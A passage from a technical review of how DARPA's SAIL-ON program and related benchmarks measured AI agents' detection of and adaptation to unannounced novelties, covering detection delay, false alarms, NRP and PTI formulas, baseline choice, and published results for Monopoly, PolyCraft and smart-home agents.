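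These scores are good by the program's standards. On six of the eight types of smart-home novelty, the blind agent would have had a higher CDT share than OTACON, a shorter delay and no more false alarms. It could also shorten its delay by accepting more false alarms. If it reported at episode 40, it would be correct for the 11 of 21 possible starting points that fall between episodes 30 and 40, giving it a CDT share of 52%, a false-alarm share of 48% and a mean delay of 5 episodes.

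The same trick would have worked in Angry Birds. Pinto and colleagues gave their agents 10 to 20 normal game levels before the novelty and 100 levels after it. If each number in that range was equally likely, an agent that always reported at level 21 would have detected every novelty with a mean delay of 5 levels. They report delays for eight combinations of agent and novelty, and only one is shorter, at 4.3 levels. There is no sign that these agents used the trick, which requires knowing how many normal levels to expect and that a change will come. The protocol did not give agents the number of normal levels, but it did assume they knew that each trial contained exactly one change.

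The program's main defence was to keep the range secret. That protection weakened as builders gained experience with the tests, and it ended when Washington State published the range. A wider range would help even if builders knew it. If the novelty were equally likely to enter at any of the 200 episodes, reporting at episode 51 would be correct in only about a quarter of trials. An agent could still get a CDT share of 100% by waiting until the last episode to report, but its mean delay would be almost 100 episodes.

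Withholding correct answers until the agent reported novelty was another defence, but the penalty for waiting appears only in the scores for performance after the novelty, and it is small for the episode-51 agent. The novel part of a smart-home trial lasts 161 days on average, so an 11-day wait takes up about 7% of it. The rule may also encourage agents to report novelty too early. The published description does not rule out that a false alarm unlocks the correct answers too. If it does, an agent could report novelty on the first day, accept worse detection scores, and have more data to learn from than its rivals.

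Trials with no novelty are a stronger defence, because an agent that always reports at a fixed time will raise a false alarm in every one of them. Evaluators would have to score these trials separately, because if 10 trials out of 100 had no novelty, the blind agent's overall false-alarm share would be only 10%, slightly lower than OTACON's on one type of novelty. They would also have to change the denominator of the CDT share, since even a perfect agent could correctly detect novelty in only 90 of the 100 trials.

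It is unclear whether SAIL-ON ever ran trials without novelty. Its scoring software can process such a trial, giving it a delay of −1 as a marker, but a programmer might include this simply to prevent a crash. SAIL-ON's formulas describe a trial as a normal part followed by a novel part, and every trial in the published smart-home and Angry Birds experiments had both. Holder, Eaves and colleagues write that their agent did not know whether novelty was present, so it could not rely on novelty arriving. But none of their scores measures how often it would have raised an alarm in 200 normal days.

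### Why ordinary accuracy fits badly

The program could have applied machine learning's standard measures for yes-or-no judgments to each episode. Accuracy is the share of episodes the agent correctly labels as normal or novel. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, recall is the share of novel episodes in which it raises the alarm, and F1 combines precision and recall. Pinto and colleagues tested these measures on two Angry Birds agents, which they call A and B, with 18 novelties and 50 trials for each.

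Agent A had an accuracy of 16% on one novelty, although it did not correctly detect it in any trial. Agent B's accuracy on another novelty was only 14%, even though it correctly detected that novelty in 54% of trials and raised no false alarms. Agent A's recall was 10%, the same as the share of trials in which it raised a false alarm. It seems to have raised the alarm too early in those trials and left it on, so every novel level in them counted as a success.

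Agent B's accuracy was low for a different reason. It apparently kept turning its alarm on and off. The agent took about 53 levels on average to detect the novelty, which left about 47 of the 100 novel levels. If it had kept its alarm on for those levels in 54% of trials, its recall would have been about 25%, but the published figure is 4%. The CDT share does not penalize this switching, because one alarm after the novelty is enough. Pinto and colleagues assume that an agent's alarm stays on once raised. For agents that break this assumption, they suggest counting only trials in which the alarm stays on from detection until the end.

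The mix of normal and novel levels also distorts the standard measures. With at most 20 normal levels and 100 novel ones, a few early false alarms barely affect the totals. In one case, Agent A raised a false alarm in 16% of trials and still had a precision of 99% and an F1 of 96%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving normal and novel levels equal weight, but an agent that always reports novelty and one that never does both score 50%, although neither has detected anything.

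Pinto and colleagues therefore treat a false alarm as spoiling the whole trial, whether it comes one level too early or ten. They argue that an agent that reports too soon doesn't know how many normal levels remain, so it deserves no credit for a near miss. This is fair within a trial, but it makes trials of different lengths hard to compare. If an agent has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in each normal episode, its chance of at least one is between 10% and 18% over the 10 to 20 normal levels of an Angry Birds trial, and between 25% and 39% over the 29 to 49 normal days of a smart-home trial. So although Pinto and colleagues call their measures independent of the number of normal episodes, and the formulas are, an agent's scores will still depend on that number.

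They also argue that an agent with a high CDT share and a long delay is generally preferable to a fast one that misses most novelties, because it has more potential to improve by becoming faster. That makes sense for choosing between research prototypes. For an agent already in use, the choice depends on how much harm each novel episode does while the agent carries on as before, and on what somebody has to do after a false alarm.

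### Separate normal runs and threshold-free curves

False alarms are easier to compare across tests if evaluators count them on separate runs where nothing changes. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* for agents that play video games and control simulated robots. Their detector uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the agent will observe next, and reports novelty when observations diverge from those predictions in a particular way. On normal runs of four Atari games, its false-positive rate was 1% or less, compared with 17% to 43% for an earlier detector, RIQN.

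RIQN was sometimes much faster. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it detected one mild disturbance after about 6 time steps, while the new detector took about 52. But RIQN's false-positive rate in the balancing task was as high as 68%, and Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest a trade-off between its speed and its false positives. SAIL-ON's false-alarm share could have revealed the same weakness. An advantage of a separate normal run is that evaluators can make it long enough to measure even a low false-alarm rate, because its length does not depend on when a novelty has to enter.

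Zollicoffer and colleagues also differ from SAIL-ON in when they start counting the delay. They start at the first step at which the agent could have observed the novelty, while SAIL-ON started at the episode in which the novelty was introduced. A Monopoly agent, for example, cannot notice a changed building rule until some player has a reason to build, and SAIL-ON counted that wait as part of the delay. Counting from the first observable step measures the agent's skill more fairly, but the evaluators must work out for every trial when the change became visible. SAIL-ON's method is simpler and measures the whole period in which the agent worked under false assumptions.

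Zollicoffer and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC) so that their results don't depend on one threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel observation gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well an agent's scores separate novel observations from normal ones, but not whether the agent reports a change in time. In a harder version of the Atari game Kangaroo, the new detector and RIQN both had an AUC of at least 0.99, but the new detector reported the change almost at once, while RIQN took 94 steps.

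A curve of delay against false alarms would keep the timing. Researchers who monitor disease outbreaks and similar events use one called the activity monitoring operating characteristic. Pinto and colleagues considered it but rejected it because it uses the rate of false alarms, and they cared only whether a trial had any. Plotting the share of trials with false alarms instead of the rate seems an easy way to meet this objection. The program's software already calculated results at nine thresholds. Plotting these as nine points on such a curve would have shown whether one agent was better than another or merely less cautious.

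Some recent tests of language-model agents also score both speed and false alarms. *OpenSec* (2026) tests agents that respond to cyberattacks. It scores how long an agent takes to first act to contain an attack, and the number of wrong actions per episode. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek took containment action in all 40 episodes, but their false-positive rates were between 90% and 97%, so the containment rate alone would overstate how well they detected attacks.

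### Scoring novelty in a continuous stream

SAIL-ON's scores depend on dividing experience into trials with one novelty each. Many real systems instead face a continuous stream of data in which new categories keep appearing, such as new kinds of network attack. Gaudreault and Branco (2025) proposed an evaluation framework for this setting in *Prioritizing the Essential*. Gaudreault's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (2026), describes the framework in more detail.

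Their counterpart to detection delay is time to detection, the number of items of a new category that arrive before the algorithm first assigns one to a new group of its own. Items of other categories don't count, so an algorithm is not penalized if the new category is rare. A second measure, time to classification, covers the period after that first detection. It is the average number of items from the category that the algorithm sets aside as "unknown" before each one it classifies. SAIL-ON has no equivalent of this second measure, because its detection delay ends at the first alarm.

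In place of the shares of detected and false-alarm trials, the framework uses two error rates. M is the share of novel items that the algorithm mistakes for known ones, and F is the share of known items that it mistakes for novel ones. A combined score gives both equal weight:

M₁ = 2 × (1 − M) × (1 − F) ÷ [(1 − M) + (1 − F)]

The combined score is zero both for an algorithm that calls everything novel (F = 1) and for one that calls nothing novel (M = 1). Pinto and colleagues wanted this result, which balanced accuracy did not provide. Time to detection has the same weakness as SAIL-ON's delay. In the thesis, a category that an algorithm never detects is left blank in the table, so the average covers only the categories it did detect.

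Gaudreault also shows how much a test's setup can affect its result. In more than 1,300 experiments with four algorithms on 24 datasets, he varied the time between new categories, the share of known data used for training, the share of categories known in advance and how much items of one category arrived together. When the share of known data used for training rose from 20% to 80%, the combined score of one algorithm, ECSMiner, fell by an average of 0.23 on datasets with two categories, even though the algorithm and source data were the same. Gaudreault asks researchers to report all four settings with their scores. For a SAIL-ON trial, the equivalent details would include the number of normal episodes and the range of possible injection points.

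Almost all of these measures treat every novelty as worth reporting, including a nuisance novelty, which makes no difference to the task. An agent that ignores a harmless change gets the same miss as one that ignores a disastrous change. The DARPA SAIL-ON software partly remedies this with an additional measure that scores detection only on the images or videos the agent classified wrongly. This shows whether the agent recognized novelty when its usual methods were failing.

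## How was performance after the change compared with a baseline?

DARPA asked for separate measures of detection and response because an agent can report a novelty at once and still do its job badly afterwards. To measure response, the program compared each agent with a baseline agent, a competent system that went through the same trials but had no means of handling novelty. The comparison was needed because an accuracy of 72% may be excellent if the change made the task much harder, but poor if the change made no difference.

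### Two comparisons with the baseline

The program's two main measures both start from the agent's performance after the novelty, but they compare it with different scores for the baseline. Holder and colleagues give the formulas:

- Novelty reaction performance (NRP) = agent's performance after the novelty ÷ baseline's performance before the novelty
- Performance task improvement (PTI) = agent's performance after the novelty ÷ (agent's performance after the novelty + baseline's performance after the novelty)

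Performance is measured with each domain's existing metric, such as accuracy in a smart home or the share of games won in Monopoly. An NRP of 1 means that the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the normal one. A PTI of 0.5 means that the agent does as well after the change as the baseline, which ignores the novelty, and a PTI above 0.5 means that the agent does better.

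PTI makes large advantages look small because it is the agent's share of the agent's and baseline's combined score. An agent that does 1.5 times as well as the baseline gets 0.6, and one that does three times as well gets 0.75. A PTI of 0.55 means the agent did 22% better than the baseline, even though it is close to the 0.5 that marks a tie.

NRP depends heavily on how the novelty affects the task. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a hazard if even the best agents must do worse than the baseline did before the change, a bonus if they can do better, and neutral if they can do about as well. An agent that adapts perfectly to a hazard therefore still has an NRP below 1, while an agent may exceed 1 after a bonus without adapting at all. On one hazard in Angry Birds, an agent would have looked like a failure by NRP alone, because it reached only about 14% of the baseline's normal score. Yet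 over the last ten levels of each trial, it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline.

### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose the baseline's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when a novelty enters, while agent A's falls from 0.88 to 0.72 and agent B's from 0.96 to 0.72. Both agents have an NRP of 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90 and a PTI of 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.50) = 0.59. The scores match because A and B differ only in their performance before the novelty, which neither formula uses.

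| | Before | After | NRP | PTI | Share kept | Share kept ÷ baseline's share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent A | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 82% | 1.31 |
| Agent B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 75% | 1.20 |

Agent A kept 82% of its performance after the novelty, and agent B kept 75%. The novelty would have hurt any agent, so it makes sense to divide each figure by the 62.5% that the baseline kept, which gives 1.31 for A and 1.20 for B. Comparing each agent's lead over the baseline before and after the novelty gives the same results. A's lead grew from 10% to 44%, and 1.44 ÷ 1.10 = 1.31. B also finished 44% ahead, but it had started 20% ahead, so less of its final lead came from how it handled the change.

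None of the measures that Holder and colleagues list for the program includes this correction. However, Holder, Eaves and colleagues report that the smart-home software records every agent's performance before and after the novelty, so anyone with those figures can make the correction.

*NovelGym* (2024), which describes a software platform for testing agents in open worlds, defines "novelty impact" as an agent's performance before the novelty minus its performance immediately after. If A and B immediately fell to 0.72, A's impact would be 0.16 and B's would be 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the baseline. Subtraction and division give the same ranking here, but they don't always. A weak agent that fell from 0.40 to 0.24 would also have an impact of 0.16, although it kept only 60% of its performance.

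B is the better choice for a user, even though A has the higher retained share, because B did better in the normal world and equally well in the changed one. The retained share is useful to a researcher who wants to know whose method of coping with novelty works.

### How quickly an agent recovered

An average over all post-novelty episodes can hide a slow recovery. The program therefore also calculated NRP for the first 10% of those episodes, and PTI for the first 10% and the last 10%. Program documents call the scores for the first 10% "initial," those for the last 10% "asymptotic," and those for all post-novelty episodes "overall."

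Suppose the novel part lasts 100 episodes and the baseline, a system that ignores the novelty, scores 0.50 throughout. Agent A scores 0.72 throughout. Agent B averages 0.52 over the first ten episodes, 0.78 over the last ten and 0.72 overall, so the two agents' overall scores are still identical. But A's initial NRP is 0.90 and B's is only 0.65. B starts out barely better than the baseline and finishes ahead of A, so its PTI rises from 0.51 to 0.61, while A's is 0.59 in both periods.

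A's flat scores are harder to interpret because performance alone can't show which of two explanations is right. A may have adapted within the first episode, or it may be what Holder and colleagues call a "robust" agent, one whose method depends little on what changed.

Pinto and colleagues proposed a measure of improvement that needs no baseline, called double-ended novelty reaction performance. It is the agent's final performance divided by the sum of its initial and final performance. B would get 0.78 ÷ (0.52 + 0.78) = 0.60, and A would get 0.50. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that a score near 0.5 can mean either that the agent never adjusted or that it adjusted immediately. Chadwick and colleagues planned to use the measure alongside NRP in the military domain.

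The initial and final scores also don't show when the agent recovered. Suppose one agent performs at 0.50 for ten episodes and at 0.80 for the other 90, while a second performs at 0.50 for 90 episodes and at 0.80 for the last ten. Their initial and final scores are the same, but their overall NRPs are 0.96 and 0.66, so the overall score belongs alongside the other two. *NovPhy* addresses this by plotting the agent's success rate over the novel part of the trial. It reports the area under that curve and the success rate at the end, without comparing either to a baseline. *NovGrid* (2022), which introduces a simple grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, counts the interactions an agent needs before its performance settles.

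SAIL-ON measured "asymptotic" performance over the last 10% of a trial, even if learning had not levelled off as the term suggests. *NovelGym* takes its final measurement after the agent has met a set criterion for convergence. SAIL-ON's fixed cutoff suited a program about quick adaptation, but a slow learner's final score may be well below what it would eventually reach.

### What the choice of baseline does

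A weak baseline makes every agent look better. If the baseline in the example had fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, A and B would each have an NRP of 1.20 and a PTI of 0.71 without performing any differently. Their order would not change, because both are measured against the same system. But the scores would be misleading as a measure of how well an agent did in absolute terms, and in any comparison between domains whose baselines differ in strength.

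In Monopoly, the choice of baseline can greatly change an agent's NRP. A player no better than its opponents wins 25% of four-player games, but Thai and colleagues report that their evaluators used a stronger baseline, an agent with common Monopoly strategies built in and a win rate of 65%. The earlier agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* won 76.48% of games under normal rules. If it played equally well after a novelty, its NRP would be 1.18 against the 65% baseline and 3.06 against a 25% one. The 65% baseline also limits the highest possible NRP to 1.54, the score for winning every game. The best score Thai and colleagues report is 1.52, which leaves that agent almost no room to show that it can exploit a change.

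An agent that is good at the task can have an NRP above 100% without adapting to the novelty. Thai and colleagues also calculated NRP for the games before the novelty. Their agent scored 122% to 150% in those games and 113% to 152% after the novelty. In the team's own tests, the same agent with its novelty handling switched off won between 68% and 76% of games, depending on the type of novelty. Divided by 65%, that is an NRP of 105% to 118%. These internal tests were separate from the blind evaluation, so the figures are only a rough guide.

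PTI has the same weakness. In the smart-home tests, OTACON often outperformed the baseline before anything changed, because its developers had tuned its classifier further. Part of its advantage after the novelty therefore came from this earlier tuning.

In Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues found no clear best agent to use as a baseline, so they averaged the scores of three past competitors. An average depends less on the quirks of one program, but it is a less meaningful comparison because it doesn't represent an agent that anyone could have used instead.

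Ratios also make sense only if a score of zero means no ability. *NovGrid* subtracts the score of an agent that acts at random, which can change the ratio considerably. If random choices would earn 0.40 on the changed task in the example, the baseline is 0.10 above chance and agent A is 0.32 above it. A's performance is then 3.2 times the baseline's, compared with 1.44 times using the raw scores. The military domain's scale had a related problem. Chadwick and colleagues gave an agent 1 for destroying the target without friendly casualties, 0.5 for aborting the mission without casualties, and 0 for failure. If the baseline averaged 0.90 before the novelty, an agent that aborted every mission afterwards would have an NRP of 0.56. Whether that is too generous depends on whether an aborted mission is worth half a successful one.

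### How one trial can dominate an average

According to the DARPA SAIL-ON documentation, the program's software calculates each measure for each trial and then averages the results. With plain ratios, a trial in which the baseline scores close to zero can dominate the average. Suppose an agent and the baseline both score 0.50 in nine trials, and in the tenth the agent scores 0.20 and the baseline 0.01. The ratio is 1 in nine trials and 20 in the tenth, so the average is 2.9. The agent appears to do almost three times as well as the baseline, though it did no better in nine of the ten trials. Dividing the agent's total score by the baseline's gives 1.04.

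PTI is less affected by this because no trial can count for more than 1. The average PTI in the same ten trials is 0.545. PTI also treats the agent and the baseline evenly. If an agent does twice as well as the baseline in one trial and half as well in another, its average ratio to the baseline is 1.25, which looks like a win. But the baseline's average ratio to the agent is also 1.25. The average PTI is 0.5 for both.

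If the baseline score is exactly zero, a plain ratio can't be calculated, and the agent gets a PTI of 1 however little it achieves. If the agent also scores zero, PTI can't be calculated either. Pinto and colleagues handled this case by giving a score of zero to any agent whose final performance is zero.

NRP is less prone to this problem because its denominator comes from the normal world, where a competent baseline should do well. It can still be distorted when the normal part of a trial is short. Thai and colleagues mention a novelty that enters at the fifth game of a tournament, after only four normal games. In about one tournament in nine, a baseline that wins 65% of its games in the long run would win only one of those four, and the agent's NRP for that tournament would be 2.6 times too high. Using a fixed baseline win rate for every tournament, as the Monopoly evaluators did, avoids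 this.

### What harmless changes do to the scores

A nuisance novelty does not change the baseline's performance, so an agent has no loss to prevent. An agent as good as the baseline gets a PTI of 0.5 and an NRP of 1, whether or not it could have handled a serious change. Agent B from the example would stay at 0.96 against 0.80 and get a PTI of 0.55 and an NRP of 1.20, only because it already outperformed the baseline before the change.

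Holder, Eaves and colleagues found this pattern in the smart home. Switching on extra sensors or switching off the sensors in one room had little effect on performance, and speeding up the resident's day had almost as little. On these three types of novelty, OTACON's overall PTI was 0.506, 0.507 and 0.515, and its overall NRP was between 1.04 and 1.06, although it correctly detected the change in at most 22% of trials. When visitors came to the home, its NRP was only 0.92, but its PTI was 0.60, the highest of all eight types. Ranking the results by NRP would suggest that OTACON coped better with the three changes that had little effect than with visitors, where it gained most over the baseline.

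Harmless changes also dilute an agent's average PTI. OTACON's mean PTI is 0.54 over all eight types and 0.56 over the five that clearly affected performance. The gap would be wider in a test with a larger share of harmless changes, so the average depends partly on how many the designers included.

Designers can screen out novelties that barely affect a baseline agent's performance. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) measured a baseline agent's normal win rate at Monopoly in 20 runs of 10,000 games each, and counted a novelty as viable only if it raised or lowered that win rate enough. But this screen also rejects changes that a cleverer agent could exploit. The extra sensors in the smart home did not hurt the baseline's performance because it kept working without them, but an agent that retrained on the new readings might have become more accurate. Reporting such novelties separately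 seems better than discarding them.

### Why the baseline does not adapt

The smart-home baseline was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Washington State trained it on normal days and never retrained it. A fixed baseline is useful, even if it may seem easy to beat, because its loss of performance shows how much the novelty harms an ordinary system. If the baseline learned during the trial, its later scores would mix the damage with the recovery, and a serious novelty could look mild. A fixed baseline also gives every team the same point of comparison from one evaluation to the next, and it represents the realistic alternative of leaving the old system running until somebody retrains it.

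Only a comparison with an agent that keeps learning can show whether special methods for handling novelty are any better than ordinary continued learning. *NovGrid*'s baseline keeps learning, using only rewards from the environment. Holder, Eaves and colleagues added a comparison system called IDEAL, which retrained the classifier after every day on up to 100,000 recent examples. Unlike OTACON, IDEAL received correct answers from the start of the trial and did not have to detect anything first. OTACON still did better on one of the eight types, so IDEAL is not a true upper limit, although they describe it as the best possible adaptation.

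The most direct test of a novelty-handling method is to run the same agent with the method switched off, as Thai and colleagues did, so that both versions have the same skill at the task. But if every team did this, each would be compared with a different agent, and a team could improve its result by making its switched-off version worse. Using one fixed baseline for all teams, and publishing each agent's own performance before the novelty, gives most of the same information and still allows teams to be ranked.

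### One name, several formulas

Published scores with the same name may come from different formulas. The formulas differ mainly in whether the score is a ratio or a share, and in which part of the trial it covers. The table gives agent A's scores under four definitions, assuming that its performance stays at 0.72 and the baseline's at 0.50 until the end of the trial.

| Definition | NRP | Final improvement over the baseline |
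|---|---|---|
| Holder and colleagues, and Washington State's smart-home tests | 0.90, a ratio over all post-novelty episodes | 0.59, a share |
| DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation | 0.90, a ratio over the last 100 samples | 1.44, a ratio |
| DARPA SAIL-ON's image-classification code | 90, a percentage over all post-novelty samples | None |
| Pinto and colleagues | 0.47, a share over all post-novelty episodes | 0.59, a share |

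Two versions of final improvement are easy to confuse because both are called asymptotic PTI. Equal performance scores 0.5 if the measure is a share and 1 if it is a ratio. A score of 0.59 therefore means the agent did 44% better than the baseline if it is a share, but 41% worse if it is a ratio. Pinto and colleagues call the share asymptotic novelty reaction performance, although it compares the agent with the baseline after the novelty, as PTI does. In their version of NRP, a return to the pre-novelty standard scores 0.5 instead of 1.

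The choice of samples affects the NRP of an agent that is still improving. If agent B performed at 0.78 over its last 100 samples, its NRP would be about 0.98 under the documentation's definition and 0.90 over the whole novel part. The program's software does not appear to follow the documented definition. The NRP function in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.image_classification* takes the agent's "post" accuracy, which DARPA SAIL-ON's metrics code calculates over every sample after the change. The code calculates accuracy for the end of the test separately, under a different name.

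"The first 10%" has two meanings. Holder and colleagues define it as 10% of the post-novelty episodes, which would be about 16 days in a typical smart-home trial. Holder, Eaves and colleagues used 20 days, or 10% of the whole trial. They also write that OTACON's initial PTI was above 1.0 on one type of novelty, but PTI is a share and cannot exceed 1.0. They evidently meant NRP, because their results for that type give an initial NRP of 1.026 and an initial PTI of 0.511.

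## How did agents score on changes they had not been told about?

SAIL-ON's agents often detected hidden changes, and some raised few or no false alarms. How well they adapted is harder to judge, because some agents were far better than the baseline before anything changed, and some did well after changes they never detected. The most detailed published results are for Monopoly, PolyCraft and the smart home, and most appear in papers by the teams that built the agents.

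### Detecting hidden changes in Monopoly

Georgia Tech's agent kept a knowledge graph, a store of facts and rules about the game, such as the price of Baltic Avenue and where a player lands after rolling a five from there. After every step, the agent compared what it observed with this store and reported a novelty if something no longer matched. Peng and colleagues report that it detected 73.8% of the novelties the University of Southern California team had hidden, with no false alarms.

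The agent detected 73.8% of the novelties, but the total number was not reported. The smallest total that gives this percentage is 42, with 31 detected. That would fit the library of about 45 to 50 novelties that Kejriwal and Thomas describe. With 42 novelties, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from 59% to 85%.

The agent took 5.86 steps on average. Peng and colleagues explain that it needed only one step whenever it detected a novelty, but the average also includes the full length of the games in which it detected nothing. If 73.8% of the cases took one step each, the others must have averaged about 20 steps. SAIL-ON's measure of detection delay leaves out misses and counts in whole games, not steps, so the agent's delay would probably have been zero.

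Every successful detection took one step, which also suggests that the agent could detect only novelties that are evident at first sight, such as a changed price that contradicts a stored fact. A loaded die shows up only over many rolls, so the agent must have missed any loaded dice in the hidden set.

The agent from Arizona State and Tufts did better in its own blind evaluation, published two years later. Thai and colleagues report that it detected the novelty in every trial with a new action or interaction, at all three levels of difficulty. It also detected every easy and medium "relation" novelty. It missed only some of the hard relation novelties, where its CDT share was 80%. It raised no false alarms in any group.

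Thai and colleagues attribute these misses to rules that an agent discovers only by taking a particular action, such as the changed building rule. That rule applied only to the green properties, which are among the most expensive on the board, and the agent could play all its games without owning the whole group. The three levels had more than 20 relation novelties in total, about seven each, so the 20% miss rate may come from only one or two novelties.

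A more curious agent might have bought the green properties to see what happened. But it would have lost some games that way, and would have had to test many other parts of the game too. An agent that plays only to win will miss changes in the parts of the game it avoids. Those changes don't harm it directly, but it may miss an opportunity.

The near-perfect scores cover only three of the eight types of novelty and exclude the "agents" type, such as an opponent who adopts a new strategy. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent had no model of its opponents' strategies and so could not detect a change in them. The paper mainly describes a detector written as a logic program, but this was slow, so for the external evaluation the team replaced much of it with ordinary Python code that used the game simulator.

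### How much did the Monopoly agent adapt?

The agent's win rate, both before and after the novelty, equals the NRP score that Thai and colleagues report times the baseline's 65% win rate.

| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 92% → 99% | 84% → 88% | 89% → 93% |
| Interaction | 81% → 85% | 93% → 87% | 79% → 74% |
| Relation | 96% → 95% | 86% → 79% | 98% → 94% |

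The agent won 99% of its games after easy action novelties, but it had already won 92% before them, so 27 of its 34 percentage points over the baseline came from being very good at Monopoly rather than from handling novelty. In another experiment, two copies of the agent played against a fixed-strategy player and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and together the copies won 86% of the games.

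Averaged over the nine groups, the agent's win rate was 88.6% before the novelty and 88.2% after. The change within individual groups ranged from a 7-point fall to a 7-point rise. Differences of this size may mean little, because the nine "before" figures range from 79% to 98%, when they should be about the same since all the tournaments started under ordinary rules. Either luck had a large effect or the groups differed in some way that Thai and colleagues do not mention. Kejriwal and Thomas write that the evaluators always reported standard errors in their briefings, but the published table gives only averages.

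The agent therefore kept its win rate, but this is impressive only if the novelties would have hurt an agent that ignored them. The external results don't show whether that is so, because they include no baseline score after the change. The team's own test is more informative because it compared the agent with novelty handling on and off. With it on, the agent won 83% of games with action novelties (7 points more than with it off), 82% with relation novelties (13 points more) and 90% with interaction novelties (17 points more). The standard deviations were between 5 and 9 points, so the advantage for action novelties is the least certain.

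Peng and colleagues found a much larger effect in their adaptation test, which was not blind. After the changes, their agent's win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%, and retraining brought it back to about 50%. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent without a knowledge graph also returned to about 50% but needed more training.

### PolyCraft: better detection with worse performance

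The largest published evaluation, in Goel and Lymperopoulos's *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*, tested the Tufts agent in PolyCraft over 864 trials with 288 novelties. Each trial had 50 episodes, and the first 5 to 20 had no novelty. In each episode, the agent had to build a pogo stick by gathering materials and trading, while a rival competed for the same resources. The novelties included fences around trees, a thief, and wind that pushed players off course.

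The basic version of the agent planned with explicit facts and rules. When an action failed, it corrected the rule and made a new plan. The team also tested two additions: a behavior model that learned how the other characters normally acted and flagged unlikely actions, and a trial-and-error learner that took over when the agent's other methods failed. A separate vision-only version tried to detect novelty from images alone.

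| Version of the agent | CDT share | False-alarm share | Mean delay (episodes) | NRP | Tasks completed after the novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 0.69 | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With behavior model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 0.58 | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With trial-and-error learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 0.76 | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Vision only | 56.6% | 34.1% | 3.44 | Not tested | Not tested |

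The version with both additions scored best on detection but performed worst after the novelty. Goel and Lymperopoulos suggest that the additions interfered with each other. The learner's exploration changed the world, and the other characters responded. The behavior model then flagged their responses as novel, so the agent spent more time exploring instead of building. The team ran each version only once because the tests were expensive, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

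The basic agent correctly detected 92% of novelties in the environment, such as wind, but completed only 41% of its tasks after them. When other characters took new actions, it detected 61% of the novelties but completed 94% of its tasks. One likely reason is that an agent easily notices a change that blocks its plan but has trouble overcoming it, whereas it may miss a change in another character's behavior without any harm to its task.

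Sometimes the agent succeeded by luck. In one novelty, the rival started to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic agent didn't detect the change but did fairly well because it usually mined diamonds early anyway. In another, the agent could get rubber only by breaking the tap it had attached to a tree. It never did this to get rubber, but in a few episodes the rival cut down the tree, and the agent received the rubber when it broke the tap to move it elsewhere.

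How much the trial-and-error learner helped depended heavily on the novelties used to test it. The team first tested it on four novelties they had designed so that no other part of the agent could solve them. On these, the learner raised the share of completed tasks from 0–5% to 10–59%. Over the full set of 288 novelties, it raised the share only from 64.4% to 66.6%. Although the small test shows that the learner can work, the full set gives a better idea of how often it helps. DARPA had wanted separate novelty designers to avoid this kind of misleading result.

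The full set was also only partly hidden, because the agent's builders knew 216 of its 288 novelties during development. The main results average over these and the 72 secret ones. The basic agent's overall CDT share was 83.3%, so its share on the secret novelties could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on how well it did on the known ones. It probably did not do as badly as 33%, since that would mean it detected every known novelty in every trial. But the overall average is weak evidence about changes that the builders had not seen.

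The vision model's builders set its alarm threshold using a set of known novelties, on which it detected 67% of novel episodes and raised false alarms in 19% of normal ones. They then tested it at the same threshold on nine hidden visual novelties from an outside team. It detected 85% of novel episodes, but its false-alarm rate rose to about 30%. Goel and Lymperopoulos think that the hidden novelties were easier to see and that the normal episodes included scenes unlike those used to set the threshold.

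PolyCraft also had three trials with no novelty, which the published smart-home and Angry Birds experiments lacked. The version with the behavior model raised false alarms in two of the three. Only three of the 150 episodes had a false alarm, but at that 2% rate, 64% of 50-episode trials would have at least one. An agent that runs for months would need a far lower rate.

Like the Monopoly results, the main PolyCraft results omit the baseline's score after the novelty, so one can't tell how much the Tufts agent's novelty handling helped. The baseline was an ordinary planning program that scored within 15% of the Tufts agent before the novelty. Goel and Lymperopoulos write that its performance fell significantly afterwards. The Tufts agent's NRP of 73.5% shows that the changed tasks were harder or took more actions, since every action lowered the score. Exploring therefore lowered an agent's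 score even if it eventually found a solution.

### The smart home: large differences between types of change

The smart-home evaluation of OTACON reports the baseline's performance before and after the novelty. Holder, Eaves and colleagues ran 90 trials for each of the eight types of novelty, 30 at each level of difficulty. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the 90 trials. An overall PTI of 0.5 means a tie with the baseline.

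| Change in the home | CDT share | False-alarm share | Mean delay (days) | Overall PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra sensors switch on | 16.7% (10–26%) | 0% | 103.0 | 0.506 |
| 2. The resident's routine shifts | 94.4% (88–98%) | 3.3% | 13.5 | 0.534 |
| 3. Another person's activity is mixed in | 90.0% (82–95%) | 2.2% | 6.5 | 0.590 |
| 4. Sensors in one room switch off | 16.7% (10–26%) | 1.1% | 95.2 | 0.507 |
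| 5. Visitors arrive | 91.1% (83–95%) | 8.9% | 0.9 | 0.602 |
| 6. Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 56.7% (46–66%) | 11.1% | 36.5 | 0.525 |
| 7. The resident fakes departures | 86.7% (78–92%) | 0% | 18.7 | 0.539 |
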